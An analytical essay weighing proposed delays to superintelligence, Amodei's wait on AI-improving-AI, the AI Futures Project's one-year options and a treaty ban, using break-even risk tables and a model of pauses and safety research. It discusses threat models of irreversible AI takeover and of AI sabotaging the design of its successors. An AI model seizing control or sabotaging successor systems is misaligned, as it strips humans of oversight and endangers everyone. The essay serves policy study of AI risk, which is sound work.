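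The scores depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds the option of never launching, which leaves people with 40 years and, on the total view, loses nearly all of the future. Neither side wants it, but it stretches both scales, so the differences between the other options shrink by different amounts on the two scales. The eight-year wait then beats the 22-year wait by 0.97 to 0.93. The method does stop tiny probabilities from deciding the result, but it can't be the whole solution, because adding an option nobody would choose changes its answer.

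In a real negotiation, the delegates could also trade. Delegates for the total view could offer to pay for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later, in return for more time. The money would matter very little to their side compared with a safer launch. Bostrom told one commenter that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, just as better longevity medicine would. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them. If everyone did, and half of those who died could later be revived, the best wait for people now alive in the 20% example would rise from eight years to about 13.

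## Three proposed delays, valued on each view

In Bostrom's model, somebody can choose when to launch superintelligence. Actual proposals restrict what AI companies may do, and the length of the delay depends on how the restrictions work. Dario Amodei suggests a wait of two or three months before a new model helps build the next one. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the United States has room for a slowdown of about a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty with no end date.

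### What the proposals restrict

Amodei published an outline of possible legislation at the end of November 2026. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage on the speed limit. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would not restrict other uses of the new model, such as medical research.

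Because the wait applies to each new model, the delays add up. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

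Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime.

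The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
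- a limit on the danger each company may create, for example a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors

The one-year figure comes from the group's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up with the US if American progress stopped. The US lead is only four to eight months, but closing it would take longer because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods.

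The group now asks for more. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would gain about a year, which is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to arrange a longer delay. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an international slowdown lasting many years. The group also no longer favors its risk-limit option for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under pressure would probably approve models they shouldn't.

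Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a worldwide ban by treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes it, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. It would have no time limit, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity do it safely. Creating and raising such people would take decades, so 20 years is a fairly low estimate of how long the treaty would last.

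### What each delay costs

Ord estimates that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the galaxies out of reach. At the current death rate, 0.76% of the population dies each year. The table applies both figures to the three proposals, with a separate row for Lifland's estimate of how long Amodei's rule would actually delay advanced AI. Break-even risk reductions are in percentage points.

| Proposal | Delay | Reachable future lost | Deaths during the delay | Break-even, total view | Break-even, person-affecting view |
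|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait, counted once | 60 to 90 days | 1 part in 30 to 20 billion | 10 to 15 million | 0.000000003 to 0.000000005 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Amodei's wait, repeated | 3.5 to 5 months | 1 part in 17 to 12 billion | 18 to 26 million | 0.000000006 to 0.000000008 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| AI Futures Project's options | 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 63 million | 0.00000002 | 0.76 |
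| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | 20 years | 1 part in 250 million | 1.3 billion | 0.0000004 | 15 |

The figures in the person-affecting column rest on three assumptions: superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, the launch would be safe, and AI's medical benefits are delayed by exactly the length of the pause. The total-view column leaves out discounting and other dangers during the wait. If those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and superintelligence would end that risk, the total view's break-even rises to about 0.1 percentage points for the one-year delay and 2 percentage points for the treaty.

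In the recurring example of a 20% launch risk, a 90-day delay reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a one-year delay reduces it by 2. Both delays are worthwhile on either view.

On the person-affecting view, the treaty is slightly worse than launching today and much worse than waiting eight years. It removes 17.6 points, more than the 15 needed according to the table, but the people now alive will be older and dying faster by the end of it. With the rising death rate used earlier, about 20% of them, or 1.7 billion people, would die within 20 years. Launching today gives each person an 80% chance of reaching the long life that superintelligence might offer, while the treaty gives them an 80% chance of living until the launch, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end would only match launching today. On the total view, the treaty is far better than launching today or waiting eight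 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 20%, since they think superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. If the launch risk today is 95%, people who die during the treaty lose very little, because launching would probably not have saved them. A 20-year delay then has to remove only about 1.3 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile for people now alive, compared with about 13 at a starting risk of 50%. So someone who shares their pessimism can support the treaty without caring about future generations, as long as they expect the 20 years to reduce the risk somewhat.

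### Do cures slip by the full length of the delay?

The person-affecting figures depend on how long a delay sets back medicine. If a one-year delay in AI sets cures back by six months, its break-even risk reduction halves to 0.38 points. If it sets them back by two years, the figure doubles to about 1.5 points.

Slowing frontier AI development could leave more computing power for medicine. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to improve AI from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Researchers could then use existing models much more heavily. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If models only slightly better than today's are good enough for that, delaying superintelligence would do patients little harm. But if the hardest problems, such as ageing, need much stronger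 models, the delay would postpone the cures that matter most in Bostrom's calculation.

AI development may also catch up after a pause, because companies keep adding chips while they wait. Gan supposes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress delays the end of the period by only about five months. If cures depend on reaching the end, the pause leads to about 26 million deaths instead of 63 million. The same pause in month ten delays the end by about eight and a half months, because less research is left to speed up.

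Long trials for new treatments don't by themselves shorten the slip. If a discovery comes a year late and its trials take five years, patients still get the treatment a year late. The slip is shorter only if trials are already the bottleneck, for example because hospitals have more promising drugs than they can test.

A 20-year treaty could delay cures by more than 20 years, because it would restrict chips and research as well as finished systems. Companies might need years to rebuild their chip supply and research programs after it ended. But ordinary medicine could improve during those 20 years, so fewer people might die during the wait than assumed in the table. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

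The assumption that a delay postpones the benefits of advanced AI by its full length is reasonable for Amodei's short wait but probably too pessimistic for an early one-year pause. An error of a factor of two or three matters only if the gain from reduced risk is close to the loss from delay.

### How much risk a year could remove

The AI Futures Project gives illustrative numbers for what a year might achieve. In its example, moving at full speed from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Enforcing a limit on risk lowers that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

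Gan models the example mathematically. At full speed, a company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make AI more capable and 5% to make it safer. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger from every later AI model by the same proportion. A regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed a fixed monthly limit and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

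Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the company does nothing but safety research, for a minimum of about 17 months. Development can take up to 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted 12), which appears to leave enough time to keep both promises. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule would let the company keep both.

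The rule with the most striking result, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, works as follows:

1. For 12 months, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. It then follows its original development path, exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it can keep to the old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
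3. All the spare computing power also goes into safety research until development is complete.

This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The 8% applies when safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest level at which both promises hold under this rule. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2%. With 7.5 months of learning instead, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk is 8% at the main scenario's productivity.

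A fall of 67 points is enormous beside the 0.76 points that a year's delay costs people now alive. It would still be large if far fewer people expected disaster. Suppose the risk at full speed is 5%, close to the lower end of the typical answers that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. If the rule removes the same proportion of the danger, the risk falls to about 0.3%, and the gain is still six times what the delay costs. (Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. If some takeovers would leave people alive, the gain on a person-affecting view is smaller.)

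These results come from a scenario, not measurement, and nobody knows how productive safety research really is. The main scenario assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose that figure to make a 12-month pause reproduce the AI Futures Project's example of 40%, so the model cannot serve as evidence for that example.

We can, however, calculate how productive the research needs to be. Gan's rate would remove about 64% of the remaining risk each year, and the recurring example assumes 10%. If the launch risk is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if safety work removes more than about 3% of the remaining risk that year. On the total view, counting only the loss of galaxies, removing less than a billionth is enough. People who accept the person-affecting view and a 20% risk can therefore expect much slower progress than Gan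 does and still support a one-year delay. If they put the launch risk at 5%, safety work would have to remove about 14% a year to justify the delay, which is more than the 10% in the recurring example.

### When slowing down adds danger

All of this assumes that the delay itself is harmless. Gan also finds that if safety research achieves nothing, whether risk rises or falls depends on the design of the slowdown. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating every model, including the dangerous ones. A rule that only older models may help with AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most towards the end, when models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company waits while its models are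 still fairly harmless, then uses its extra chips to get through the dangerous stages faster.

Amodei's wait is a short version of the older-models rule. Gan's version uses a lag of 21 months, so the 16.8 points are a poor guide to a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the direction of the effect is a concern. The AI Futures Project sees slowing the last stages as an advantage. It argues that time is most valuable then because more capable AI can help with safety research, and that the rule delays the point at which AI could sabotage the design of its successors. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) slightly prefer a cap on computing power but would ideally combine it with a lag, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag brings more lasting benefits.

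The disagreement is partly about whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. If they do, Gan finds that it is best to pause at once, and that a year's pause that moves research computing power into safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the early knowledge becomes useless and safety research grows three times as productive, the best pause starts in month nine and cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. That gives some support to Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but waiting gains only three points. Pausing too late is a worse mistake than pausing too early. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18 increases the risk, because the company already has a very dangerous model and little development remains in which to use what it learns.

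Another worry is overhang, the stock of unused chips and algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project warns of it if an international agreement collapses. In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause helps, but only because the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If rushed advances are more dangerous, as seems likely, the 4.7-point benefit could become a loss. For a long international agreement, the AI Futures Project proposes making each side's chips vulnerable to destruction by the other, so that neither gains by breaking the agreement. That might deter them, but it also gives the two governments a new way to start a conflict.

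### Pauses that spread, fail or never end

Bostrom also lists the possibility that development moves elsewhere. It might go underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If a ban exempted national security, it might go to the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

People who favour slowing down have several answers to the concern that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project says that Chinese companies would have fewer advanced American models to copy, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Poor security also means that racing ahead may only give China better models to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the most important American advantage is computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's and becomes more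 valuable as AI does more of the research. These are good arguments for a delay of about a year, but not for one of 20 years. Lifland accepts this, which is why he wants an agreement with China.

Such an agreement might fail even if everyone wanted it. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both in *Racing to Ruin* and analyse two companies in that position. Once the danger is high enough, each company prefers to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly, or neither trusts the other to behave rationally, they may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire,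 because a company that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

Bostrom fears that a worldwide monitoring system strong enough to enforce a ban could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a weaker one would reward those who cheat. He thinks a more limited deal might be practical, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

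A pause could also come too early. If nothing bad happened, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The AI Futures Project replies that early practice would teach governments how to pause well, and that a government planning to wait for the right moment might miss it. Its staff disagree about whether aggressive restrictions would be useful today. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development as the danger changes.

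The most serious failure on the total view is a pause that never ends. Bostrom suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. A swimmer at the edge of cold water may sincerely plan to get in but keep putting it off, and a government could do the same with a launch date. Grace replies that people won't forget such a valuable technology, but this doesn't fully meet the worry, because people can keep postponing something they haven't forgotten.

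Suppose a pause has a probability q of becoming permanent, and superintelligence is the only route to most of humanity's potential. The pause is then worthwhile on the total view when

(1 − q) × (chance of a good launch after the wait) > (chance of a good launch now)

In the recurring example, the chance of a good launch is 80% now, 80.5% after 90 days, 82% after a year and 97.6% after 20 years. The 90-day delay is therefore worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 0.6%. The limit is 2.4% for the one-year delay and 18% for the 20-year treaty. These limits are millions of times larger than the share of galaxies lost, so on the total view, whether a pause is too long should depend on its risk of becoming permanent, and the number of years hardly matters.

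Amodei's wait should easily stay within its limit, because each wait has a fixed end and development continues throughout. A company that pauses alone to use up its lead is also unlikely to stop for good, since it has no reason to keep waiting once a competitor catches up. Bostrom considers an international ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. Whether 18% is a comfortable margin for a treaty with no end date is a political judgement that also depends on the launch risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% today and would fall to 50% during the treaty should accept up to a 90% chance that the treaty never ends.
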